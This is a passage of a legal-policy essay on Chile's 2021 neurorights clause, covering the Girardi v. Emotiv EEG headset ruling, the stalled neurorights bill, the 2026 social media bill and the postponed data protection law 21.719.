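| Breach of constitutional rights | None found | Numbers 1 and 4 of article 19 |

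The Supreme Court did not order either of the measures that would have protected other users directly, and its judgment did not stop Emotiv from selling the headset while the authorities studied it. Monti's statement that the court granted a large part of what Girardi had asked for is therefore generous.

Emotiv's defence also affects what the deletion order could cover. If the research copies were anonymous, the company could not identify Girardi's, and the order could not apply to them. Any copies it could identify as his were personal data, which would make the defence wrong. The court could order the deletion without deciding whether the copies were anonymous, but anyone checking compliance would have to decide that.

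### Which rule decided the case?

Without the 2021 clause, Emotiv would still have had to delete the recordings, as the Court of Appeals had already decided. The point about research consent comes from Law 20.120, and the customs certificate is unrelated to neurorights. Only the demand for an examination before sale would have lost its main legal support. No statute required an examination, and the court based its demand on a state duty to give new technologies "special attention and care", wording that resembles the clause's instruction to protect brain activity "especially". The clause therefore seems to have had some influence, but on the part of the judgment with the weakest legal basis.

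Chilean critics are harsher. Pablo Contreras, a legal scholar who contributed to the Kamanau volume, reads the clause as a guideline and an instruction to lawmakers, and says it played no decisive role in the outcome. Pino Pino argues that the court mentioned the clause but did not apply it, because the court never said what the clause requires or measured Emotiv's conduct against it. Pino Pino's criticism is hard to answer, since even after the ruling a company could not tell from the clause what it may do with an EEG recording.

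The court found breaches of numbers 1 and 4 of article 19 but said little about either. It did not explain how selling a headset without a permit had affected Girardi's psychological integrity. It treated number 4 as a right to privacy and did not mention its guarantee of personal data protection. Contreras thinks this guarantee should have been the basis for the deletion order.

The two sides had argued most about Law 19.628, the data statute. The Supreme Court summarised their arguments on it and decided none of them. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) complain in *Neuroderechos en Chile* that the judges never said whether brain recordings are personal data or, if so, whether they are sensitive data, which have stronger protection. An answer would have helped later claimants, including people whose data come from devices other than headsets.

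The court relied mainly on Law 20.120 to reject Emotiv's defence, but that law fits the facts awkwardly. Article 11 covers research "in a human being", and Contreras objects that the court never explained why this includes analysing anonymised recordings. Belisario and colleagues point out that the statute is stricter than the data protection law, and that the judgment leaves unclear how a company like Emotiv should apply it. For example, a headset maker with thousands of customers has no obvious person to sign the required record as director of the research centre.

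The court also gave the missing customs certificate as a reason for its decision. Bravo explains that the ISP issues this certificate so that imported goods can travel from customs to a warehouse by an approved route. The ISP has required it since 2018 to keep track of imports, and the certificate does not show that a product is safe or lawful to sell. Bravo adds that an individual who imports a device for personal use has to apply for the certificate. If he is right, the court faulted Emotiv for lacking a document that Girardi should have obtained.

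### A landmark or a deletion request?

Pino Pino concludes that this was a personal data case and that it is historic only for mentioning neurorights. Emotiv had already offered to delete the recordings, so a customer could have solved the problem by asking the company to delete them. Belisario and colleagues agree that the right to have data deleted should have settled the matter, and think the court created an expectation that current law cannot satisfy.

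Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (2024), call the ruling a landmark and the first in the world on neural data. The paper misprints the case number as 1.080-2020. They mainly argue that ordinary data protection law protects neural data poorly. Data statutes apply only when information can identify someone, but a recording that identifies nobody today may do so once techniques improve, and may then reveal much more about the person. They propose treating neural data as an exceptional category, as some lawyers already do with genetic data.

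This is a serious argument for better legislation, but it doesn't show that the 2021 clause was necessary. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves write that the Supreme Court could have classed neural data as sensitive by interpreting the existing statute. They also say the health authority confirmed that Emotiv lacked the relevant authorisations, but the ISP had reported the opposite, and the court itself made that finding.

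In his preface to the volume edited by Sánchez and colleagues, Yuste calls the judgment a small but very important step and expects it to make neurotechnology companies revise their contracts. He writes that the court found that Emotiv had accessed Girardi's brain data without permission, and that it relied on earlier case law about biometric data. Neither point appears in the judgment. A more recent article, *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos* (Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo, 2026), calls the ruling historic but is also imprecise about it, listing violations of numbers 1, 4, 6 and 24. The court found violations only of numbers 1 and 4, so Girardi's claims about conscience and property failed.

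The critics have the stronger argument about the legal basis. The ruling was still new in that a country's highest court held that a company had violated constitutional rights by selling a consumer EEG headset, and that accepting terms and conditions does not amount to consent to research. The deletion order was also a real remedy. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* takes it as proof that Chile's neurorights language was not merely symbolic, but the Court of Appeals had granted the same remedy without that language.

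### A test case by the clause's author

Girardi bought the headset a few months after Congress passed the amendment he had co-written, and sued within ten days of opening an account. Sánchez and Colombara write in their introduction that the foundation needed a precedent to expose the companies' "toxic" business model and confirm in court the protection the constitution already gave. Colombara had defended the amendment before the Senate committee.

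Belisario and colleagues call the lawsuit a *mise en scène* meant to lend legitimacy to the neurorights bill then before Congress. They argue that Girardi, a doctor and experienced politician, took the risk voluntarily and was not a vulnerable consumer. Pino Pino similarly invokes an old principle of private law that people may not contradict their own earlier conduct to someone else's detriment. Girardi knew that the device captures brain data, accepted the terms and then complained about the capture.

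Neither objection seems fatal. Lawyers often choose claimants and facts to test a rule, and a law that nobody tests may stay unclear for decades. Belisario and colleagues acknowledge that strategic litigation can be a powerful tool for protecting rights. The case depended partly on whether clicking through the terms counts as valid consent, so a court could hardly reject Girardi's claim because he had clicked. His motives do not affect whether the same click counts as valid consent for other users.

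The main drawback of staging the case was that it gave the courts few facts to work with. As far as they knew, nobody had hacked, sold or misused Girardi's recording, and he had never asked Emotiv to delete it. The procedure also left no room for expert testimony. The Supreme Court therefore had no concrete injury to compare with the words of the clause, which may help explain why it wrote about permits. A case brought by a user whose employer had obtained her recordings without her knowledge would have raised a harder and more useful question.

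### The ISP's answer

The case went back to the Court of Appeals, where the authorities had to report on what they had done. According to Bravo, the customs service replied in January 2024 that it would treat the Insight as a medical device if the ISP classified it as one. The ISP reviewed the file again and concluded that it was not a medical device, and four outside experts it convened agreed.

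According to Stanford Law School, the ISP's technical report of March 2024 assessed the headset by its intended use. Under Chile's sanitary rules, a product that uses EEG is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes, such as diagnosis or treatment. Emotiv presents the Insight as a product for research and personal use, so the ISP concluded that the headset fell outside the agency's ordinary powers. The ISP's database also lists a formal decision on the headset's status, Resolution 3147 of 31 May 2024.

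The ISP complied with the Supreme Court's order to evaluate the headset within its powers, and reported that those powers did not cover the headset. The order therefore achieved almost nothing for other users, since sellers still needed no authorisation. Contreras had predicted this difficulty, asking what the ISP was supposed to do differently the second time and which law allowed it to. He wrote that if Congress took the clause seriously, it would have to consider giving an authority the power to examine such devices.

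The ISP also noted that if the judges still regarded the Insight as an instrument for research on human beings, they had sent the case to the wrong office. Under the regulations for Law 20.120, the health ministry's regional offices supervise such research. Bravo does not report that anyone took the case to those offices.

He argues that the ISP's finding undoes the core of the judgment. In his view, if the Insight is not a medical device, it does not permit research on human beings either, so Law 20.120 does not apply and Emotiv did nothing illegal. This goes too far, because whether a company does research with people's data depends on what it does with the data, not on how the health authority classifies the device, and Emotiv itself marketed the Insight for research. The court's point about consent could therefore survive the ISP's report, but the court's finding that Emotiv needed a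 health authorisation could not.

Bravo's broader complaint is that the court replaced the expert agencies' judgment with its own without showing that they had made a mistake. In his view, the agencies had already weighed the headset's risk and decided to exempt it. But in the replies he quotes, the ISP and the ministry said only that existing rules did not require an authorisation. They did not say that they had studied what a company could learn from the recordings. The Supreme Court had a point that the authorities had not examined these problems before, but it had no legal power to make them do so. A clause that leaves the rules to a future statute could not give it that power.

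### Did Emotiv comply, and has anyone used the clause since?

It is not clear whether Emotiv deleted the recordings. Bravo's account of the compliance stage covers the two authorities but not the company. Emotiv had offered to delete the data before either judgment, so it had little reason to refuse. But a Chilean court would struggle to check servers abroad and could impose only a small fine. Emotiv changed its privacy policy in June 2022, more than a year before the Supreme Court ruled. The change was partly to the company's advantage, because the new policy no longer counted EEG data as personal information.

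Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties to the case, so the ruling's wider effect depends on whether other judges follow it. There is little sign yet that they have. When Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo reviewed Chilean case law on neurorights in July 2026, they discussed only Girardi's case. A later court may still have applied the clause, since legal scholars comment on very few protection rulings.

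A later case about iris data suggests that the Supreme Court's relaxed approach has not become the norm. In July 2024 the Valparaíso Court of Appeals rejected a protection action over a scheme that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. According to Bravo, the main reasons were that the claimant had sued the wrong party and had not shown that the alleged act took place or that the action was filed on time. The court added that ordinary lawsuits were the proper way to challenge such a scheme. If the Supreme Court had applied standards that strict in 2023, Girardi would probably have lost.

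## The laws meant to carry out the clause

Since October 2021, the constitution has required Congress to regulate the use of technology on people. According to *Documento de Trabajo Neuroderechos Nro. 5 2021* (2021), the senators had introduced a bill for this purpose, the neurorights bill (Boletín 13.828-19), on 7 October 2020, the same day as the amendment. The amendment passed within about a year, but the bill has still not become law. In November 2026 the Chamber of Deputies instead passed a bill on children's use of social media, part of which began as a proposal to protect brain activity under the 2021 clause.

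### What the neurorights bill would do

As introduced, the bill defined neurotechnology as non-pharmacological devices, methods and instruments that allow a direct or indirect connection with the nervous system. This definition clearly excludes drugs, but it is hard to name much else that it excludes. Because it includes indirect connections, a lawyer could argue that it covers a television, which reaches the brain through the eyes. Belisario and colleagues quote a narrower definition from the researchers Oliver Müller and Stefan Rotter, which requires a direct connection between technical components and the nervous system.

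The bill defined neural data as information obtained from the activity patterns of neurons, the wording Maldonado criticized for leaving out devices that measure blood flow. It also applied the organ donation law to this data. Chilean law forbids the sale of organs, so under the bill people could not have sold recordings of their own brain activity.

Consent is the central rule. The 2020 text prohibited any intrusion into the brain using neurotechnology without the person's free, express and informed consent, including in medical settings. Belisario and colleagues describe the requirement as strict and specific, so accepting a headset maker's general terms would not count as consent to research. The Supreme Court reached the same result against Emotiv, but only by applying a statute written for laboratories and hospitals.

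The bill would also require registration with the ISP before anyone uses a neurotechnology on people. This could have changed the outcome of Girardi's case, because the ISP found that it had no power over a headset without a medical purpose. Under the bill, the requirement would depend on the device's connection to the nervous system, regardless of how the maker describes its purpose.

The sanctions look less well suited to companies. According to Belisario and colleagues, the bill extends Law 20.120, the research statute, to neuroscience and neurotechnology. Under article 19 of that law, anyone who runs a biomedical research project without the required authorizations loses the right to practise their profession for three years, and permanently for a second offence. Neurologists have good reason to fear this penalty, but it doesn't fit a headset company in San Francisco, which has no Chilean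 professional licence.

*Protegiendo la mente*, a philosophical analysis of the bill, argues that the bill's concept of "the mental" is too vague, and that this could make it hard to base legal protection on it. The senators kept the word "mental" out of the constitution but left it in the bill's title.

### Patients who cannot consent

Clinicians objected to the bill early on. In 2021 Ruiz and colleagues argued in a medical journal that it would prohibit brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into computer commands, for patients who cannot consent. They argued that this would leave some of those patients isolated. Pablo López Silva, who writes on the philosophy of mind and psychiatry, also criticized the bill that year.

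Belisario and colleagues make the broadest version of the objection. They say the definition of neurotechnology could include deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, and electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a brief seizure under anaesthetic to treat severe depression and some other psychiatric illnesses. It could also include monitoring brain function during surgery and spinal stimulation for chronic pain. They warn that the bill threatens to outlaw some of these treatments.

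That objection is too strong for most patients. A wide definition does not prohibit anything by itself, and the consent rule allows any treatment the patient agrees to. People with Parkinson's disease normally agree to deep brain stimulation before the operation, and most people having planned surgery can agree to monitoring in advance. The objection is serious for patients who cannot consent, such as someone who arrives unconscious after a stroke or someone so ill with depression that they no longer speak.

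A stroke might leave a woman awake but unable to move, speak or blink. Her doctors want to fit her with an EEG headset linked to a computer, which would let her answer yes or no by detecting the change in her brain signals when she imagines moving a hand. The headset falls within the bill's definition because it connects to her nervous system, and the 2020 text applied in medical settings too, so the doctors need her consent before they put it on. But she could only express consent by using the headset. Unless another rule allows someone to decide for her, the doctors have to leave her unable to communicate.

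Chilean law already has such a rule. Under Law 20.584, the 2012 statute on patients' rights, a representative can decide for a patient who is unable to, so the woman's husband could agree to the headset today. Article 15 also allows doctors to act without anyone's consent if delay would risk death or serious lasting damage and they cannot reach a representative.

He might lose that power under the bill. When two statutes conflict, lawyers often prefer the newer or more specialized one, and the neurorights bill would be both. A judge could conclude that Congress had deliberately required the patient's own consent for anything that touches the brain. Ruiz and colleagues' fear is therefore reasonable, but a single sentence preserving the 2012 exceptions would remove most of it.

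Later amendments probably did not settle the matter. According to the thesis *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, the bill amends both the patients' rights law, Law 20.584, and the research law, which suggests that its drafters wanted the statutes to work together. Belisario and colleagues write that the bill's consent requirement is in line with both. Yet in the same article, accepted in July 2025, they present the clinical objections as if they still applied in full. That could be true only if the bill leaves out the exceptions in Law 20.584 that would let the woman have her headset.

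Clinicians also had a recent reason to distrust Congress on this subject. As passed in 2012, article 28 of Law 20.584 barred people with a psychiatric or intellectual disability who could not express their will from taking part in scientific research. Congress wanted to protect them from abuse, but the rule also obstructed research into their illnesses. Belisario and colleagues treat the episode as a warning about over-restrictive laws. A consent exception is also hardest to write for research, because the emergency rule covers treatment that benefits the patient, and a study may not benefit its participants.

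López Silva raised the case of a person who, fully informed, agrees to a change in their brain that then causes severe psychological harm. The bill's main prohibition does not apply because the person consented. A court would have to decide whether the harm is an unfortunate side effect, like those of many medical treatments, or an injury for which someone is responsible. Ordinary malpractice law could probably deal with a surgeon, but it is less clear who would be responsible for a device the person bought and used at home.

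### Six years in Congress

The Senate passed the neurorights bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where the committee on future, science, technology, knowledge and innovation has been studying it. Stanford Law School reports that the committee heard presentations on the bill in the week of 6 April 2026 and scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste, for the following week. There is no sign of a vote in the Chamber since then, so as of December 2026 the bill seems not to have advanced since April, more than six years after the senators introduced it.

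Belisario and colleagues thought Congress was unlikely to revive the bill, and pointed out that the president had not renewed its urgency. In Chile the president can ask Congress to deal with a bill within 30 days ("simple" urgency) or 15 days ("suma"). A chamber faces no penalty for missing the deadline, but the request affects which bills committees work on. The April hearings show that Congress is still considering the bill, but they don't commit it to a vote.

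The same committee moved a different technology bill much faster in 2026. In July it approved proposals on children and social media in principle. On 7 September the government lowered the urgency from "suma" to "simple" while the committee was voting on the details, and the committee had to suspend the vote (Martínez, 2026, *Cambio de urgencia del gobierno obliga a suspender votación de proyecto*). The chair called the members back for the next two days, and the full Chamber passed the bill on 24 November.

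The deputies had obvious reasons to prefer it. Most Chilean parents know how social media affect evenings at home, while few have seen an EEG headset. The child psychiatrist Elías Arab cites an OECD report that puts Chilean adolescents first in time spent connected to social media, at more than 45 hours a week (Arab (2026), in *Neuroprotección*). The clause gives Congress the same duty whether or not voters care about the subject, but voters seem to have influenced the timetable more than the clause did.

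### The social media bill

One of the proposals the committee merged linked social media to the 2021 clause. CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) describes three of them. Boletín 18.318-19, on "algorithmic responsibility and digital protection", was meant to safeguard brain activity and human rights in digital environments under a constitutional mandate. Boletín 18.246 set different rules for different kinds of platform to prevent compulsive use. Boletín 18.224 required companies to verify users' ages and report on risks, and banned addictive interfaces for minors. A fourth proposal had been added by September.

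The first proposal was an ordinary bill that cited the constitution, although CNN Chile confusingly writes that it creates a "constitutional statute".

The Chamber approved the merged text by 132 votes to none, with one abstention, and sent it to the Senate. Puranoticia's *Cámara aprueba y despacha al Senado proyecto que prohíbe el registro* (2026) summarizes the main rules. Children under 14 may not register for or use social media, and those aged 14 to 17 may do so only with extra safety and privacy settings. The bill bans addictive algorithmic design aimed at minors, along with infinite scroll, automatic playback and rewards for staying online. Private messaging, email and educational platforms are exempt. Platforms with more than 200,000 monthly users in Chile must publish a yearly report, including the criteria their algorithms use to recommend content.

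Much of the substance of the proposal about brain activity seems to have survived in the approved text, but its constitutional basis is much harder to find. El Ciudadano's *Cámara aprueba proyecto impulsado por Manouchehri que prohíbe redes sociales* (2026) reports that the text incorporates the statute on algorithmic responsibility promoted by Daniel Manouchehri, a Socialist deputy who chaired the committee. That is the title of the proposal, Boletín 18.318-19. Neither El Ciudadano nor Puranoticia mentions brain activity or the 2021 clause when describing the rules. A reference may remain in an opening article on the bill's purpose, which journalists tend to skip, but none of the duties the two outlets describe depends on it.

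The provisions El Ciudadano describes bar companies from using data on minors' behaviour to target advertising at them, and from creating and selling profiles based on their habits and emotions. The bill also restricts emotional manipulation by AI, including systems that simulate suffering or induce guilt to keep a child from ending a conversation. An emotional profile built from taps and viewing times is mental data inferred without measuring the brain. So although the proposal began with the duty to protect brain activity, these rules would apply just as well if the clause had never mentioned the brain.

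The bill is also far more enforceable than the clause. The Personal Data Protection Agency would supervise it and could order companies to correct their practices. When deputies asked who would enforce the law, the children's ombudsman, Anuar Quesille, recommended involving the agency. Foreign platforms with a significant presence in Chile would need a legal representative there, whereas the court in Girardi's case had to contact Emotiv by email. Fines could reach 10,000 monthly tax units, roughly 700,000 US dollars, which is two thousand times the highest fine for ignoring a protection ruling. That is still small for a company like Meta, so the power to ask a court to suspend access to a platform may worry it more. Parents could claim damages, which the protection action does not offer.

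### Useful breadth or a blank cheque

One can see the 2026 proposal as proof that the clause was sensibly broad. Its drafters were worried about implants and headsets, but six years later deputies could invoke it over infinite scroll and manipulative chatbots. The extension also had some basis in the original debate, in which Girardi had cited Cambridge Analytica and Tinder as examples of manipulation.

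Even a conversation changes brain activity, a problem that had already come up in the Senate debate. If changing brain activity is enough to bring something under the duty, Congress could cite the clause for a law on almost any subject. The phrase does not help deputies decide which changes are harmful or how much restriction a harm justifies, so they have to rely on other things, in this case evidence about children's mental health and their own views on parenting.

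Arab's column shows how far the idea can expand. For Arab, neuroprotection means protecting the biological, psychological, social and cultural conditions in which a young person develops autonomy, judgment and freedom. Schools, housing and family policy would all fit this definition. Arab also blames platform design for a clinical crisis and cites studies in which more than 60% of Chilean children and young people had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Those symptoms may well be connected to the 45 hours online, but the two figures do not show that one causes the other.

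Arab is more precise about the remedy, proposing a mandatory assessment of how any digital technology the state provides to children would affect them. An official could apply that rule because it identifies who must act and when. Five years after Chile gave brain activity special protection in its constitution, Arab writes that the country's science and technology policy lacks an explicit principle of neuroprotection.

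Congress did not need the clause to pass the social media bill. Article 63 of the constitution already allows it to make general rules on any subject, and Australia introduced a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025 without a constitutional provision on the brain. The clause did give Manouchehri's proposal an argument, because a deputy could say that the constitution required action, which sounds stronger than saying that action would be wise.

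That argument might also matter in court. If platforms claimed that the law violated freedom of expression or the right to do business, the government could answer that the constitution requires special protection for the brain. The clause would add little to the government's case, since protecting children is already a strong reason for restricting companies. It could add more to the case for a worse law, such as one restricting a hostile news site because its stories supposedly cause stress and stress alters the brain. A judge should reject that argument, but would have to rely on the older rules on free expression because the clause does not provide a limit.

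A more modest way to connect the social media bill to the constitution is through the clause's general instruction, which is not limited to the brain. Recommendation algorithms are a technology that companies use on people, so on this reading the bill would partly fulfil the instruction. Although the instruction is too broad to give further guidance, this reading avoids stretching "brain activity", a term the drafters chose for recordings and implants, to cover scrolling.

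The clause's breadth has done little harm so far because the bill has its own age limits, bans and penalties, which companies can consult. It does more harm when a judge has only the clause to apply, as in the Emotiv ruling.

### When Congress does not legislate

Nobody can force Congress to pass the neurorights bill. The Constitutional Court can review bills and existing laws, and article 93 lets it act if the president fails to promulgate a law that Congress has passed, but it has no power to act when Congress fails to pass one. The protection action applies to omissions, so a claimant could try to sue over the delay. However, the constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress and the president, and a Court of Appeals would very probably refuse to order them to use it. The 2021 clause would make the claim harder still because it sets no deadline, so it is difficult to say on what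 day the delay became unlawful.

Some constitutions provide a remedy when the legislature fails to pass a law they require. Portugal's Constitutional Court can declare that this has happened, but it can only notify the legislature. Brazil goes further with the *mandado de injunção*, a legal action for people who cannot exercise a constitutional right because the necessary law is missing. Brazil's 1988 constitution gave public employees the right to strike on terms that a statute would set, but Congress still had not passed that statute by 2007. The Supreme Federal Court then ruled that the law on private-sector strikes would apply to public employees until Congress did so.

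The Chilean Supreme Court did something similar when it applied the research statute to Emotiv, though it had no such action available. Unlike the Brazilian court, it did not say that it was filling a gap or explain why the borrowed law fitted.

Chilean courts can still apply the clause case by case, but they cannot create a register of devices, give the ISP new powers or set fines. The neurorights bill would do all three, so a ruling is a poor substitute for it.

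An international court could in theory put more pressure on Congress. Article 2 of the American Convention on Human Rights requires states to pass any laws needed to give effect to the rights in the Convention. In 2001, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Chile to change its law to end prior censorship of films, in a case over its ban on *The Last Temptation of Christ*, and Chile amended its constitution that year. But the Convention does not mention brain activity. A victim would have to rely on its rights to personal integrity or privacy and go through the Chilean courts first, which would take years. The claim would be just as strong against a country without a neurorights clause.

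The senators could have avoided much of this problem by setting a deadline for the statute, or by keeping the consent rule from their October 2020 motion in force until Congress passed it. Congress would have had good reasons to refine that rule, including the need to provide for patients who cannot consent, but in the meantime Chileans would have had a definite prohibition to rely on.

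## The clause and ordinary statutes through changes of government

The 2021 clause has kept exactly the same wording under three presidents: Sebastián Piñera, who promulgated it; Gabriel Boric, who led a left-wing government from March 2022; and José Antonio Kast, a conservative who succeeded him in March 2026. Over the same years Congress passed a data protection law with a regulator and heavy fines, then postponed it before it took effect, and the Kast government set out to rewrite the main AI bill. The clause seems to have been much more durable than the statutes, but this is less impressive because it had a good deal of luck and the statutes contained much more that could be cut or changed.

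### Two rejected constitutions

On 4 September 2022, 62% of voters rejected a draft constitution written by an elected convention. On 17 December 2023, 56% rejected a second draft, written by an elected council in which Kast's Republican Party was the largest group. Either draft would have replaced the whole constitution, including article 19, so the two-thirds rule that protected the clause in Congress would not have preserved it. In 2021 Senator Insulza hoped that the convention would keep the clause.

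The 2022 draft constitution did not include the neurorights clause. Article 21 protected physical, psychosocial, sexual and emotional integrity, without mentioning brain activity or the information it produces. Article 98 required science and technology to follow bioethical principles and respect human dignity, the sentience of animals and the rights of nature. It resembled the clause's opening sentence but gave lawmakers no instruction about the brain. Article 29 recognized neurodiversity, but it covered the rights of neurodivergent people, such as autistic people, not neurotechnology.

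The 2022 draft was not weaker on technology overall. It dropped the sentence about the brain, but Article 376 would have written an autonomous data protection agency into the constitution, so an ordinary majority could not have abolished it. A headset user might reasonably have accepted that exchange.

The 2023 draft probably kept wording close to that of 2021, alongside personal integrity in article 16, the draft's long list of rights. That would make sense because a commission of experts chosen by Congress prepared the first version and stayed closer to the existing constitution than the convention had.

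If voters had approved the 2022 draft, the clause would have been in force for less than eleven months, and the Supreme Court would have decided Girardi's case without it. The clause survived because voters disliked other parts of the draft. The campaigns were mostly about other subjects, such as indigenous autonomy and the abolition of the Senate in 2022, and abortion and social rights in 2023. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the results about whether Chileans want constitutional protection for brain activity.

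### How many votes it takes

Congress can also amend the constitution, and doing so has become easier. In August 2022, Law 21.481 lowered the two-thirds requirement in article 127 to four sevenths of sitting members, or about 57%. The Senate had grown from 43 seats to 50 in March 2022.

| | Chamber of Deputies (155 seats) | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to amend article 19 in 2021 | 104 | 29 of 43 |
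| Votes the clause received in 2021 | 143 | 39 of 43 |
| Votes needed to amend article 19 since August 2022 | 89 | 29 of 50 |
| Majority of all members | 78 | 26 of 50 |

The Senate threshold is 29 votes both before and after the change by coincidence, because two thirds of 43 (28.67) and four sevenths of 50 (28.57) both round up to 29. But blocking an amendment to article 19 now takes 22 senators or 67 deputies, up from 15 senators or 52 deputies in 2021.

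The clause passed with 39 more deputies and ten more senators than it needed, so the threshold made no difference to its adoption. It matters only to a later majority that wants to remove the clause. If the president supports removal, that majority now needs four sevenths of each chamber, just 11 deputies and three senators more than a bare majority of members. If the president rejects the amendment outright, article 128 requires two thirds of both chambers to insist on it.

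The clause is therefore only moderately entrenched. Since its adoption, legislators have made the constitution easier to amend, for reasons unrelated to brain activity. Other countries that rely on entrenchment face the same risk, because later legislators can change the amendment rule as well as the clause it protects.

### What the data protection law would do

The most important statute for neural data is Law 21.719, which rewrites the 1999 data protection law that the two sides argued over in the Emotiv case. Michelle Bachelet's government sent Congress one of the two bills behind it, and a group of senators proposed the other. Boric signed the law in November 2024, according to the official text in the Diario Oficial, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024).

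Several provisions closely match the issues in Girardi's complaint. The law applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour, and it requires them to keep a working contact address. The company has to prove that it obtained consent. People cannot sign away their rights to see their data or have them deleted, which would be hard to reconcile with a licence described as irrevocable. The law also defines anonymous and pseudonymous data separately, and the recordings in Emotiv's numbered accounts would almost certainly count as pseudonymous and so remain personal data.

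The procedure also suits technology disputes better than the protection action does. A company has 30 days to answer a request, extendable once by another 30. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the person can complain to the new Personal Data Protection Agency. The agency can require information from the company and open a period for evidence, and it must decide within six months. It can fine a company up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about 1.4 million US dollars, for the most serious breaches. For repeat offenders that are not small businesses, the maximum fine can rise to 4% of annual revenue.

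The law does not name neural data. Its definition of sensitive data, the category with the strongest protection, includes health, the "human biological profile", biometric data, beliefs and sexual orientation. A lawyer for a headset user would have to fit an EEG recording into one of the listed types, but each presents a problem.

A recording that a clinic uses to look for epilepsy would count as health data, but a gamer's concentration score is harder to classify that way.

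Article 16 ter defines biometric data as data on a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" their unique identification, such as a fingerprint or an iris. Brain signals can identify people, as they did in the Binghamton experiment with 45 volunteers, though an experiment of that size doesn't prove that a recording could single out one person among millions. An EEG recording may qualify as biometric data even when the company never tries to identify anyone, if "allow" covers anything that could identify someone. But if the processing must actually serve to identify the person, a stress score doesn't qualify.

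Brain recordings might count as part of a person's biological profile, because Article 16 bis lists genetic, proteomic and metabolic data only as examples. If they do, the rules are very strict. Even with the person's consent, a company may process such data only for purposes that special health laws provide for, so it might have no lawful way to process recordings from a gaming headset. The article also prohibits processing these data if they were collected at work, in schools, in sport or for insurance, unless a law expressly allows it. That would protect a worker whose employer makes her wear a headset. A regulator may still hesitate to adopt a reading that outlaws an entire product.

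A judge or regulator choosing between these readings could cite the 2021 clause's duty to protect brain activity "especially" and pick one that treats recordings as sensitive. This use is modest, but it is probably the best one for the clause at present. The argument would be stronger if the data law had been written to carry out the clause, but article 1 of the law ties it to article 19, number 4, of the constitution, on privacy and personal data. Congress spent three more years finishing the bill after the clause was adopted and did not add neural data to the list of sensitive data, though doing so would have taken only a few words.

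The new law may even protect people less than the Supreme Court did when their data is used for research. The court held that accepting a headset's terms is not consent to a study. Article 16 quinquies presumes a legitimate interest in processing data exclusively for scientific research that serves the public interest, and allows indefinite storage with suitable safeguards. Article 16 bis lets researchers use health and biological data without consent on similar grounds. A company could argue that its research fits these exceptions, but it would have to show that the research serves the public interest, which a study meant only to improve its own product might not do. Law 20.120 would also still govern research on human beings.

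### Putting off the data law

Law 21.719 gave companies and public bodies two years to prepare and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026) reported that by August ministers were considering either delaying the whole law or changing only the rules for the agency. On 1 September the Kast government sent the Senate a bill to do both, postponing the law by a year and enlarging the agency's board from three members to five. According to the law firm Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), the official purpose is to implement the law gradually and allow time to set up the agency.

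The argument for a bigger board is reasonable, because with three members, one absence leaves two people to decide and a second absence stops the board from working. Rijo (2026), in *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027*, quotes the government's message on this point and notes that Chile's financial markets regulator went from three proposed commissioners to five for the same reason.

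A more basic reason for a delay was that the government had not appointed anyone to run the agency. The 2024 law contributed to this problem because its transitional rules let board members take up their posts only once the law was in force. They would have had to begin enforcing it on the day they arrived, before publishing the guidance companies needed to comply. A delay alone would only have postponed this problem, so the bill also had to bring the appointments forward.

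The Senate's constitution committee approved the idea unanimously in October. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) stresses that the bill leaves the substantive duties unchanged. Felipe Harboe, a former senator who co-wrote one of the original proposals for the data law, suggested introducing the law in stages and keeping the substantive rules in force, which would have let people rely on their new rights while the agency was still being set up. The committee instead kept a single start date and moved it slightly earlier, from December to 15 October 2027.

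The full Senate had approved the bill by 31 October (El Tipógrafo, *Postergan hasta 2027 vigencia de Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026), with 33 votes in favour and 6 against (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026). The Chamber of Deputies followed in mid-November (BioBioChile, *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia*, 17 November 2026). 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) also gives the missing agency as one reason for the delay. The final bill provides for early appointment of the board, and the government expects the agency to settle how it will apply the law before October 2027 (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026).

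A vote of 33 senators is enough to amend the constitution, which takes 29, but one short of the 34 needed to appoint the agency's board, since the president's nominees need the support of two thirds of sitting senators. The Senate can therefore delete the words about brain activity from the constitution more easily than it can appoint the board of the agency that would protect brain recordings in practice. The high bar for appointments is meant to keep the regulator independent, but it also allows 17 senators to leave it without a board. El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the board, install the agency and publish its guidance on time.

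The delay also affects the social media bill that the Chamber passed on 24 November, which relies on the same agency to supervise platforms. If the Senate passes the bill quickly, Chile could ban addictive design for minors with nobody in office to enforce the ban.

### The AI bill and the digital integrity bill

Congress has been considering a general AI law since 2023, and the bill was before the Senate in 2026. It is modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, sets strict conditions for high-risk ones before they reach the market, and leaves most others alone. In September, Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that Kast's science ministry was preparing an amendment to replace this preventive approach with a more flexible one. Experts told Corvalán that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without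 leaving people's rights unprotected.

Protection for inferred mental data depends largely on which parts of the European model the ministry drops. The EU Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a ban protects a worker whose employer estimates stress from a camera, even if no one measures the brain. A flexible law could keep the ban and drop the paperwork for high-risk systems. It could also replace the ban with voluntary guidance, leaving the worker to rely mainly on the data law.

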